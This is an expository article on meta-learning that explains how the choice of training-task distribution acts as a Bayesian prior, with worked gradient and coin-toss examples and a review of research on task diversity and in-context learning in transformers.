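# How the choice of training tasks shapes what a meta-learned system learns

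## Learning to learn from a distribution of tasks

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a machine-learning system on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. In ordinary machine learning, a system trains on one problem, such as telling cats from dogs, using a learning method that people fixed in advance. In meta-learning, training changes all or part of the learning method. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them. The idea became popular again with deep learning, once there was enough data and computing power to run it at scale.

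What a meta-learned system learns depends on its training tasks. If every task was to fit a straight line, training never rewarded the system for fitting curves.

### Terms and objective

A *task* is a single learning problem, such as fitting a regression, mastering a game or training a network. Hospedales and colleagues define it loosely as a dataset plus a loss function, which measures error. Each task's data are split into a training set, from which the system learns, and a test set, on which it is evaluated. Training tasks are drawn from the *task distribution*, written p(T), which determines which tasks can occur and how often.

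Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a photograph collection with many kinds of animal but only ten pictures of each, too few to train an ordinary classifier. Telling cats from horses takes much the same skills as telling cats from dogs, such as finding the animal and looking at its ears and silhouette. A system can therefore practise on many such pairs and then learn a new pair from only a handful of pictures.

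*Meta-training* is this practice across tasks, and it has two nested loops. The *inner loop* is learning within one task, and the *outer loop* is the slower training that shapes how the inner learning works. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as running over the examples of one task and the outer loop as running over the set of tasks. A *held-out task* is one that experimenters exclude from meta-training to check afterwards how well the system learns something new.

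Let ω stand for everything the outer loop can change, and let A<sub>ω</sub>(D) be what the inner loop produces from a dataset D. The objective of meta-training is then

$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim p(T)}\; \mathcal{L}_T\big(A_{\omega}(D_T^{\text{train}}),\, D_T^{\text{test}}\big)$$

In words: make the expected loss *after learning* as small as possible, averaged over tasks drawn from p(T). A system gets no credit for doing well before it has seen any data from the task, only for where it ends up. And because the objective is an average, p(T) works as a set of weights. A task that turns up twice as often counts twice as much, and a task that never turns up counts for nothing. (There is a Bayesian reading of this too. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, note that under squared error the best possible learner returns the posterior mean, with the task distribution in the role of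 the prior.)

### One step of meta-training by hand

In a simple example, each task is to fit a line through the origin, y = wx, where the slope w differs from task to task. The model has a single weight θ and predicts θx. Its inner loop is deliberately limited to one step of gradient descent on one example. The outer loop sets only φ, the starting value of θ. This is a small version of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Hoppmann and Scholz treat as the foundational gradient-based method. MAML searches for a starting point from which a few ordinary training steps produce good performance on every task.

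Suppose φ is 0 and p(T) yields two tasks, with slopes 1 and 3. In both, the training example lies at x = 1 and the test example at x = 2. The inner loss is (θ − w)², its gradient is 2(θ − w), and with a step size of 0.25 the inner update is

$$\theta' = \varphi - 0.25\cdot 2(\varphi - w) = \frac{\varphi + w}{2}$$

So θ moves halfway to the true slope. Starting from 0, it reaches 0.5 on the first task and 1.5 on the second. At x = 2 the predictions are 1 and 3, but the right answers are 2 and 6, so the squared errors are 1 and 9. Their average, 5, is the loss that the outer loop is meant to reduce.

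That requires the derivative of the test error after learning with respect to φ. Raising φ a little raises θ′ by half as much, and the test error changes with θ′ at a rate of 8(θ′ − w). Multiplying the two rates gives −2 for the first task and −6 for the second, an average of −4. With an outer step size of 0.25, φ goes from 0 to 1. Running both inner loops again from there gives test errors of 0 and 4, an average of 2.

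Repeating this meta-training step moves φ towards the mean slope. If the two tasks are equally common, the mean is 2, and the average error there is 1. If slope 3 comes up three times as often as slope 1, φ settles at 2.5 instead, even though the model, the inner loop and the step sizes are the same.

*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable result on a task and the result the system gets. In the same example, a learner that starts at 2 ends with an error of 1 on either task, although a perfect fit was possible, so its regret is 1 on each. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) defines regret over a whole task distribution, as the expected reward of the best learning procedure for that distribution minus the expected reward of the procedure being evaluated. This measure is less strict. If we compare only learners with different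 starting values, a start at 2 has no regret under this definition, and a start at 1 has a regret of 1.

### Four kinds of learned system

*In-context learners* learn a task from examples in their input, with no change to their weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example. For every training sequence, the researchers drew a random linear function of 20 variables and some random inputs, computed the outputs, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict each output from the input–output pairs before it. They trained for 500,000 steps, with 64 sequences per step. Each function is a task, and the outer loop learns weights that let the network perform regression on whatever pairs it receives. The inner loop is just a pass through the network, with no gradient descent by the experimenters.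 Its properties can therefore differ from those of the outer loop. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) mentions a different learning rate, a different updating procedure and different inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards some solutions over others. Large language models are also in-context learners. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term "in-context learning" for the inner loop of meta-learning.

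A *learned optimiser* is a neural network that updates another network's weights, replacing a hand-written rule such as Adam. Each task is to train one network on one dataset, so the inner loop is an entire training run, or a long stretch of one. The outer loop learns the update rule. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained a learned optimiser on four small image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and inner runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU hours, compared with 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO, its best-known predecessor.

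In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting reward. A *learned reinforcement-learning rule* is a meta-trained rule by which the agent updates itself from that experience. Each environment, such as a video game, is one task. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) let the outer loop determine both what an agent should predict about its future and how it should learn from those predictions. Researchers had previously worked out both by hand over many years. In the successor system, DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) ran a large population of agents, each in its own environment. All the agents shared a "meta-network" that defines the loss each agent minimises, and the outer loop adjusted this network to improve the agents' performance. They meta-trained the first version on a standard set of 57 Atari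 games.

*Prior-fitted networks* apply the approach of Garg's transformer to tables instead of linear functions. Each task is a table in which only some rows have known labels, such as a table of patients where only some have been diagnosed. The network takes in the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels in one pass. Its training tables are generated by a program called the *synthetic prior*, which constructs a mechanism that could have produced a table and then samples a table from it. TabPFN, the best-known of these networks, was trained on about 130 million such datasets, according to *TabClustPFN* (2026). The training loss, as *InducedTFMs* (2026) writes it for a recent related network, is the general objective with error measured by how low a probability the network assigns to the true labels of the unlabelled rows, averaged over tables from the prior.

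### New data, new tasks, and tasks from elsewhere

All four kinds of system generalise in two senses. They generalise to new data within a task, as when a learner has seen some points on a line and predicts others. They also generalise to new tasks, where the learning procedure has to work on a problem that was not in meta-training. A system can succeed in the first sense on its training tasks and still fail in the second. Hospedales and colleagues call this failure meta-overfitting and describe it as relatively common, especially when there are few training tasks.

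Garg and colleagues checked whether their transformer was only recalling functions from its training. On new linear functions, its squared error, divided by the number of variables, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It had trained on 32 million functions, but even the closest of these would have left an error of around 0.2 on a typical new function, so memory alone cannot account for the result.

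Their new functions came from the same distribution as the old ones, but a new task may also come from a different distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives separate error terms for tasks from the training environment and tasks from a different target environment. The line-fitting example shows why the distinction matters. If the slopes range evenly from 1 to 3, φ again settles at 2. A held-out task with slope 2.5 then has an error of 0.25, while a task with slope −4, which this distribution can never produce, has an error of 36. Starting from 0, without any meta-training, the error on that second task would have been 16, so the meta-training that helps inside the distribution makes the result worse outside it.

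*Seldon TFM family* (2026) states that a prior-fitted network works well on a real table to the extent that the table resembles those from its prior. Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, are less sure that the link is so direct, since a network trained on a varied enough collection might handle tables that resemble few of those in it. Garg and colleagues found their transformer fairly robust on problems that differed from its training, for example when the examples contained noise and the training examples had not. The update rule that Moudgil and colleagues trained on four tiny image tasks stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger.

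Papers use "meta-generalisation" to mean different things. Hoppmann and Scholz measure it on held-out tasks from the training distribution, while Moudgil and colleagues use the word for results like the one just described, on tasks far outside that distribution. A claim that a system meta-generalises therefore means little unless the reader knows where the test tasks came from.

It can be hard to tell whether a task is new to a language model, because nobody specified the distribution of training tasks, p(T). Brown and colleagues describe this distribution as implicit in the pre-training text, and they leave open whether GPT-3 learns a task afresh from the examples in its prompt or recognises one it met in training. *From Frege to chatGPT* draws a related distinction between the two loops of learning. A problem can be new to the inner loop, which has only the current input, but familiar to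 the outer loop.

### Somebody has to choose the tasks

Someone who wants a classifier for bird photographs can collect bird photographs, but tasks seldom come ready-made. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) used more than 118,000 training photographs from COCO, a public image collection. To create tasks from them, the researchers ran the images through a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. Each feature became a task of predicting whether it was present in an image and how strongly. The researchers discarded every feature that was active on fewer than 120 images, so the final set of tasks depended on their choice of autoencoder and cut-off as well as on the photographs.

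In other work, the designer's role in choosing the tasks is even more explicit. Li and Yang draw their statistical problems from a "user-specified distribution". In reinforcement learning, *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task distribution as poorly defined and "often hand-crafted by a human experimenter with the target task in mind". Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) write in *Shaping the Prior* that language and vision models train on naturally occurring data, while a tabular model gets nearly all its assumptions from a generator that somebody designed.

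Language models are a partial exception because they take their tasks from text that people wrote for other reasons, though developers filter that text first. Tabular models that train on real tables are another partial exception. Zhao and colleagues list a few, but someone must still choose which column to predict before a table becomes a task.

According to Gupta and colleagues, meta-learning spares people from designing reinforcement learning algorithms but leaves them to design the tasks. Task design matters as much as algorithm design did, because different task distributions have different best learners. In their example, a robot that will handle objects should learn by trying out arm movements, while one that will walk should try out leg movements. Yet in May 2026, Bouadi and colleagues wrote that the design of synthetic priors had received almost no systematic study.

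## The task distribution acts as a prior

Many meta-learned systems predict in probabilities and are trained to minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to what actually happened. If training succeeds completely, such a system makes exactly the same predictions as a Bayesian statistician whose *prior* is the task distribution. A prior is the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possible tasks before seeing any data, so choosing the training tasks means choosing the system's prior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this result for sequences of observations, and *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) derives it for labelled datasets.

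### From average log loss to Bayesian prediction

In each round of meta-training, a program draws a task θ with probability P(θ) and generates a sequence of observations x from it. The system predicts each observation from the ones before it, without being given θ.

Let π stand for the system's probabilities. Multiplying its step-by-step probabilities gives its probability for the whole sequence, so its log losses along the sequence add up to −log π(x). The average over tasks and sequences is

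$$L(\pi)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\sum_{x}P(x\mid\theta)\,\big[-\log\pi(x)\big]$$

The bracket does not contain θ, because the system's output depends only on the data. We can therefore sum over the tasks first:

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{x}P(x)\log\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)$$

Here P(x) is how often the sequence x turns up in training overall, whichever task produced it. This loss splits into two parts:

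$$L(\pi)=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\pi)$$

The entropy H(P) is the loss due to randomness, and no choice of π changes it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π is from P. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the best possible system has π = P.

To get a prediction for the next observation, divide the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of the sequence so far:

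$$\pi^{*}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),\qquad P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\propto P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule. The resulting prediction is an average over the predictions of every task in the training distribution, each weighted by the task's prior probability times the probability it gave to the data so far. Statisticians call this average the *posterior predictive distribution*.

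Counting training sequences shows how a system can learn to predict according to Bayes' rule without being programmed to. Suppose the tasks are coins, and a coin's bias (its chance of heads) is 0.3 or 0.7, equally often. Among 2,000 training sequences, 1,000 come from each kind of coin. About 343 of the sequences from 0.7 coins start with three heads, as do about 27 of those from 0.3 coins. After three heads, the network has received the same input in all 370 cases, so it must give the same prediction for each. The next toss is heads in about 248 of them, or 67%, so a prediction of 0.67 minimizes log loss. Bayes' rule gives the same number. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule", which leaves the network with an ordinary curve-fitting problem.

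Müller and colleagues introduced prior-fitted networks, which are given a dataset instead of the past and must predict the label of a new input. They prove that the training loss equals the average KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's output, plus a constant. The designer only has to supply a program that samples datasets, whereas older methods for approximating a posterior need a formula, at least up to a constant, for the probability of a task given the data. The designer can therefore use priors for which such a formula would be hard to write down. For one experiment, Müller and colleagues wrote 55 lines of code that draw random straight lines as stand-ins for handwritten characters. After fine-tuning on 30 real tasks, the network classified 86.5% of characters correctly in a hard test on new alphabets, close to the best rival's 88.5%.

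### Checking trained networks against exact answers

The derivation describes a perfect minimiser, and real networks may fall short of one. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether they do on 14 task distributions simple enough to have a computable Bayesian answer. Ten were prediction problems, such as tossing a coin of unknown bias or drawing numbers from a bell curve with an unknown centre. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of two levers with unknown payouts. The objective in the bandits is reward instead of log loss, so the Bayesian benchmark is the strategy with the highest expected total reward under the prior. That strategy has to balance trying a lever to learn about it against pulling the one that looks better. The networks were LSTMs, which carry a memory from step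 to step, and every episode lasted 20 steps.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. Ten training runs per distribution, each from different starting weights, differed at first and then converged on the same behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues also compared how the two systems work internally by fitting a map from the memory states of one to those of the other. Mapping the LSTM's states onto the Bayesian ones worked well, but in the opposite direction the outputs did not always match. The researchers explain that the LSTM stores more than it needs. Only the numbers of heads and tails matter for predicting a coin, so the Bayesian solution has a single state for heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads, while the LSTM may have two. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the network behaves like the Bayesian solution than that it computes its answers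 in the same way.

These are toy problems. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-review of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* recommended acceptance but called such solvable tasks "fundamentally different from problems of real significance". The objection is fair, but a study that needs exact answers for comparison can't easily avoid such tasks.

Müller and colleagues got somewhat further. They began with Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions for which exact answers can be computed. Their network came very close to those answers on datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and it came closer as it trained on more datasets. They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown too, which rules out an exact answer. They could still rank methods, because their identity implies that the method with the lower log loss on data from the prior is closer to the true posterior.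 The network beat both standard approximations on this measure and was more than 200 times faster. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from predictions to whole posterior distributions over a model's unknowns, with samples about as good as those from established methods.

### Wrong weights and missing tasks

Two coin predictors can both be trained to the optimum and still make different predictions from the same tosses. Suppose one was trained on coins with a bias of 0.3 or 0.7, equally often, and the other on all biases between 0 and 1, equally often. By Bayes' rule, the second predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. After three heads in three tosses, the first predicts heads with probability 0.67 and the second with probability 0.80. Each prediction is correct for the coins its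 predictor was trained on, but 0.80 is overconfident if the coin comes from the first distribution.

Give both predictors a coin of bias 0.95. The first one's prediction is always a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7, so it can never exceed 0.7. More data make things no better. After ten typical tosses, the odds it gives to 0.7 over 0.3 are already about 2,000 to 1, and from then on it is almost certain of a bias that is wrong. Its excess loss per toss, compared with a predictor that has the true bias, settles at

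$$0.95\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.7}+0.05\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.3}\approx 0.20$$

Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Because the tosses are random, even a perfect predictor has an average loss of about 0.20 nats per toss on a coin with a 0.95 probability of heads. The first predictor's loss stays at double this minimum, however many tosses it sees. After 95 heads in 100 tosses, the second predictor assigns heads a probability of 96/102, or about 0.94, and its excess loss per toss goes to zero as the tosses continue.

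It would be easy to conclude that the first predictor simply had the wrong probabilities. But wrong probabilities are a much smaller problem than a missing task. Let θ* be the true task. The mixture P(x) is a sum that includes the term P(θ*)P(x | θ*), so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log\pi^{*}(x)\;-\;\big[-\log P(x\mid\theta^{*})\big]\;\le\;\log\frac{1}{P(\theta^{*})}$$

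The left side is the total excess loss over the whole sequence, and the right side does not depend on the sequence's length. Ortega and colleagues use this bound to show that the average excess per observation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of observations. If the first predictor's training had included the 0.95 coin 1% of the time, its total excess loss on that coin could never exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The limit would be 13.8 nats if the coin had appeared one time in a million, and there is no limit if it never appeared.

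| Coins in training | Prediction after three heads | Average total excess loss on a 0.95 coin, 100 tosses | Same, 1,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7, equally often | 0.67 | 20.7 nats | 201 nats |
| 0.3 and 0.7, plus 0.95 at 1% | 0.68 | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| All biases, equally often | 0.80 | 2.4 nats | 3.6 nats |

The tasks to which a distribution gives nonzero probability are its *support*, and the probabilities are the weights. Data correct a wrong weight, and do so faster when they make the tasks easier to distinguish. A task outside the support keeps zero probability whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. If the true task is missing, the predictor settles on the task in its support that is closest to the truth in KL divergence, here the 0.7 coin.

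The second predictor was trained on coins of every bias, but this does not prepare it for sequences in which one toss depends on another, because the tosses in every training task were independent. Its formula depends only on the counts of heads and tails. On a simple sequence that strictly alternates between the two, its predictions therefore stay near 0.5 and its loss stays at about 0.69 nats per toss, however long the sequence runs.

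With a continuous quantity such as a bias, no single value has positive probability, so "in the support" has to be restated in terms of the prior's density around the true value. Li and Yang recommend a density that is positive and continuous in a neighbourhood of the true parameter. If the density is zero there, the problem is the same as when the task is missing from training. If the density jumps at the true value, the prior keeps pulling the estimate towards one side even with a lot of data.

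Under somewhat stronger smoothness conditions, Li and Yang bound the prior's influence by comparing the posterior mean with the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable and uses no prior. With n observations, the typical gap between the two estimates shrinks like 1/n, faster than the estimation error, which shrinks like 1/√n.

The prior can help considerably when data are scarce. In Li and Yang's logistic regressions with 250 observations, the learned estimator's mean squared error was about 32% below that of maximum likelihood. They suggest that prior information explains the gain, and in support, two standard methods with an adjustable penalty also improved when tuned on tasks from the same distribution. At larger sample sizes the advantage disappeared and then reversed, as the network's own imprecision outweighed the prior's benefit.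 However, the prior was correct by construction because the test tasks came from the training distribution, and a designer working on real problems cannot count on such a match.

### What no free lunch means for a designer

Although leaving tasks out does so much harm, a designer cannot avoid the choice by training on every possible task equally often. Müller and colleagues explain this with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems imply, roughly, that no method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

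A meta-learned system can learn from data only if its training distribution favours some patterns over others. Suppose each possible sequence of coin tosses of a given length is a separate task, and all are equally frequent. After any initial run of tosses, exactly half of the matching sequences continue with heads. The optimal predicted probability of heads is therefore 0.5 at every step, even after a thousand heads in a row. A system meta-trained on this distribution would correctly learn to ignore earlier tosses.

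Ortega and colleagues illustrate how much predictions depend on the prior by asking what comes after 1, 2, 3, 4. Most people answer 5, but 29 also fits, because the polynomial t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 produces 1, 2, 3, 4 and then 29. Both answers are consistent with the four numbers, so preferring 5 requires a prior that gives more weight to simple rules.

No task distribution is best for all targets, because a predictor's probabilities over all sequences add up to one, and giving more to some sequences means giving less to others. Some task distributions can still be better than others in practice. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all problems equally, and patternless problems vastly outnumber patterned ones, which is not true of the target tasks people actually have.

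Adding tasks to the training distribution can do little harm to predictions on the original ones. In the earlier example, a 0.95 coin took up 1% of training. Including it multiplies the weight of the original coins by 0.99, which increases the ideal predictor's total loss by at most about 0.01 nats on any sequence from those coins. When the predictor does face a 0.95 coin, its loss is 0.20 nats lower on every toss, after an initial loss while it recognises the coin. When the trade-off is this favourable, a designer should include even tasks that seem unlikely to come up. Solomonoff's prior, which Ortega and colleagues give as an example, takes this to the extreme. It includes every program that can generate a binary sequence and halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. It therefore covers all computable patterns but still favours short programs, and nobody can compute its predictions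 exactly.

Designers with an ordinary budget have to choose which tasks to train on, and the theory gives them little help. They need to know what property the tasks must have for the system to acquire a given capability. Ortega and colleagues asked almost exactly this question in 2019 and added that they knew of no adequate formal language for answering it.

### When the premises fail

The result holds if training reaches the optimum, the network can represent the Bayesian answer, and the training distribution can produce the inputs. Real systems can violate all three conditions.

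Müller and colleagues' identity equates an imperfectly trained network's excess log loss with its average KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction, weighting each input by how often it occurs in training. An excess of 0.01 nats could mean a tiny error everywhere, or an error of a whole nat on 1% of inputs and none on the others. The loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but large errors are most likely on rare tasks, and Li and Yang warn that errors may be larger where the prior probability is small. Their guarantee for a trained network accordingly holds on average over tasks, not for each parameter value.

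This weakens the advice to include unlikely tasks at low weight. For an ideal predictor, giving a task 1% weight adds a one-time loss of 4.6 nats on that task. A real network also gets only 1% of its training examples from the task. If the network never learns to handle it, more data at test time will not help, and the task may as well be missing from training even though it is formally in the support.

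A learner may lack the capacity to match a Bayesian predictor. A Bayesian predictor would work out the slope of a line through the origin from one noiseless example, but the line-fitting learner described earlier still made errors because it could take only one small step.

Memory also limits what a network can learn. According to Ortega and colleagues, a network must be able to store everything about the past that matters for the future. For a coin, that means the counts of heads and tails. In the worst case, where every history requires a different response, the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A network without enough capacity can at best minimize its average error within that limit. Frequent tasks then most strongly influence which errors remain, and the result need not match Bayesian prediction under any prior. Transformers, too, sometimes depart from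 the Bayesian answer. Mikulik and colleagues wrote that these suboptimal solutions need further study.

The task distribution constrains a network's predictions least on inputs that training could never produce. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the data so far, and for these inputs the division is zero by zero. Suppose every training coin has either two heads or two tails, and a test sequence begins heads, tails. The training loss has no term for that input, so two networks could both have a perfect training loss even if one predicts heads next with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The prediction depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the course of training.

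The 0.95 coin is a different case in theory. Coins of bias 0.3 and 0.7 can produce any finite sequence, so the ideal predictor still has a defined prediction, but it is wrong because it stays near 0.7 and cannot exceed it. A trained network may not match this prediction, because a possible sequence may never occur in training. Under the two-coin distribution, exactly 95 heads in 100 tosses come up about once in six billion sequences. A network trained on a few million sequences has almost certainly never been trained on anything like it, and might predict 0.7, 0.9, or something worse than either.

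Sequences longer than those in training raise the same problem. The Bayesian formula still applies to them, but training did not constrain the network's output at the extra steps. Mikulik and colleagues show episodes in which LSTMs trained on 20 steps still match the exact solution at 30. Ortega and colleagues caution that accuracy on such inputs depends on how the network generalises.

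## Task diversity and the ability to solve new tasks

A perfectly trained predictor whose training tasks came from a fixed list would treat every new problem as one of those tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, however, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on lists of different lengths. Those trained on a long enough list also solved tasks that were not on it.

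### Training on a fixed list

Each task in this experiment is a regression with a vector w of 8 unknown weights. An input x is 8 random numbers, and the output is w·x plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. A training sequence contains 16 input–output pairs from one task, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. Garg and colleagues had used much the same set-up, but they drew a new w for every sequence. Raventós and colleagues drew M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution before training began, and took every training sequence from one of these M tasks, using each task equally often. They drew new inputs and noise for every sequence.

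They compared the network with two ideal estimators. One is optimal for the M training tasks. It averages the M known vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far:

$$\hat w_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

This *list estimator* is what Bayes' rule gives when the prior is the list of training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the weights slightly towards zero:

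$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=\big(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\big)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here X holds the inputs so far, y holds the outputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Bayes' rule gives ridge regression when the prior is the normal distribution itself, so ridge regression is optimal for new tasks from that distribution. It does not depend on which M tasks were on the list.

For example, suppose there is a single weight, the list contains slopes 1 and 3, and the new task has slope 5. After one example with x = 1 and y = 5, the list estimator is almost exactly 3, because a slope of 3 makes that example e²⁴ times more likely than a slope of 1 does. It stays at 3 after more examples of the same kind. Ridge regression gives 5/1.25 = 4 after one example and about 4.9 after ten.

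The main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, its errors closely followed those of the list estimator, so it was optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, it became less like the list estimator and more like ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also tested the network on tasks halfway between two training tasks. On these, it did better than the list estimator but worse than ridge regression when trained on 2¹⁰ tasks, and it matched ridge regression when trained on 2¹⁵.

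They then doubled and quadrupled the number of training sequences without changing the list of tasks. More training on the same tasks should bring a network closer to the list estimator, and it did when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768). Above the threshold, the extra sequences brought the network closer to ridge regression.

The threshold rose with the number of weights per task, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 weights to 2¹⁵ at 16 and 2¹⁶ at 32, or about 2,000 tasks per weight. It grew more slowly than the number of tasks needed to fill the space of possible weight vectors, which grows exponentially. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights during training, lowered the threshold, but the networks also performed worse. A smaller network, with 4 layers and half the width, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Making this smaller network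 deeper or wider raised the threshold, but widening the main network made no difference.

### Better results from a worse fit

These results are puzzling because the list estimator has the lowest possible training loss. Above the threshold, the network does well on new tasks only because its training does not reach that minimum.

The puzzle remains because the two estimators make meaningfully different predictions even for such a long list. On average, 16 examples provide about 15 nats of information about w, while identifying one task out of 2¹⁵ takes only 10.4 nats. By the end of a sequence, a network that had stored the list could therefore usually identify the task and predict better than ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found that their networks did not achieve all of this possible improvement.

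Another possibility is that the networks had not trained for long enough. The researchers tested this by training small networks for four times as long, up to 2 million steps. With short lists, a network first approached ridge regression and then turned back towards the list estimator. This turn came later for longer lists, roughly in proportion to M<sup>0.47</sup>, so quadrupling the list should only about double the time. But with more than 2¹⁰ tasks, the networks didn't turn back within 2 million steps. This is good evidence against a lack of training, although it can't rule out a much later turn, especially as the learning rate was falling to zero.

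The network does more than remember a blurred version of the list. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the list estimator that replaces each task with a small cloud of similar tasks, and they chose the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks. The network still did better. They also repeated the experiment with weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. Beyond the threshold, the networks matched the optimal estimator for Laplace tasks. This shows that they learn something about the distribution that produced the list, rather than using ridge regression whatever the tasks are.

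An ideal predictor trained on 30,000 tasks gives zero probability to any other task, but a real network can generalize from them to a wider range of tasks. A designer with a limited set of training tasks may therefore still get a network that solves new ones.

Whether training on more tasks reduces accuracy on those tasks depends on the learner. In a related regression problem, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a learner with fixed features to one that learns its own. More training tasks narrowed the gap between seen and unseen tasks for both. The learner with fixed features became less accurate on its training tasks, while the one that learned its features mainly improved on new tasks.

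### Why networks stop short of memorising

A network may learn to solve new tasks because it lacks the capacity to store all its training tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this possibility with two-layer transformers and Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. Each training task was a chain with 10 states and its own table of transition probabilities. A network can store all the tables and identify which one applies, or it can count transitions in the current sequence, which also works for new chains.

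Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the first, the network memorises the tables. Between the two, it first learns to count transitions, then switches to memorising with more training. Above the second, it appears to go on counting indefinitely. They attribute the first threshold to the relative speed at which the two solutions form. They suggest that the second reflects limited storage, because above it the network could not reliably encode and retrieve any of the chains.

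If a storage limit determines when networks generalise, larger networks should need more training tasks before they do. The two network sizes tested by Raventós and colleagues fit this well. The main network has eight times as many weights as the small one, by the usual formula for transformer layers, and its threshold is about eight times as high. But widening the main network did not raise its threshold further, which suggests that storage is not the whole explanation.

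Other explanations assume that networks prefer simple predictors. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft and colleagues model a trained network's behaviour as a weighted mixture of a memorising predictor and a generalising one. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, report that this model assumes a scaling law and a bias towards low Kolmogorov complexity, which is a preference for predictors that short programs can compute. Because a program that lists the training tasks gets longer with every task and a program for ridge regression does not, this bias should favour the general rule as the number of tasks grows. To apply the model, however, researchers have to estimate the complexities and fit parameters to the networks' behaviour.

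Cagnetta and Christensen avoid this by deriving how much data each solution needs. In their model, a task is a topic, which is a set of probabilities for K words. There are D topics, and each of N training documents contains T words drawn from one topic. The memorising solution has to learn about DK numbers, one for each word in each topic. An ideal learner that knows everything except these numbers has an average excess loss per word of about

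$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

The general solution estimates a new topic by counting the words so far and adding one to each count. A learner can find this rule by fitting about K² numbers, however many topics there are. With many topics, the network therefore learns the general solution first and keeps it for a period that grows in proportion to D. Eventually it has seen enough data to learn the topics themselves. One-layer transformers matched both predictions, and their loss on new topics first fell and then rose.

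Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general solution will inevitably disappear as the amount of data grows, unless a limit on the network or its training preserves it. In a related result, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports that the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

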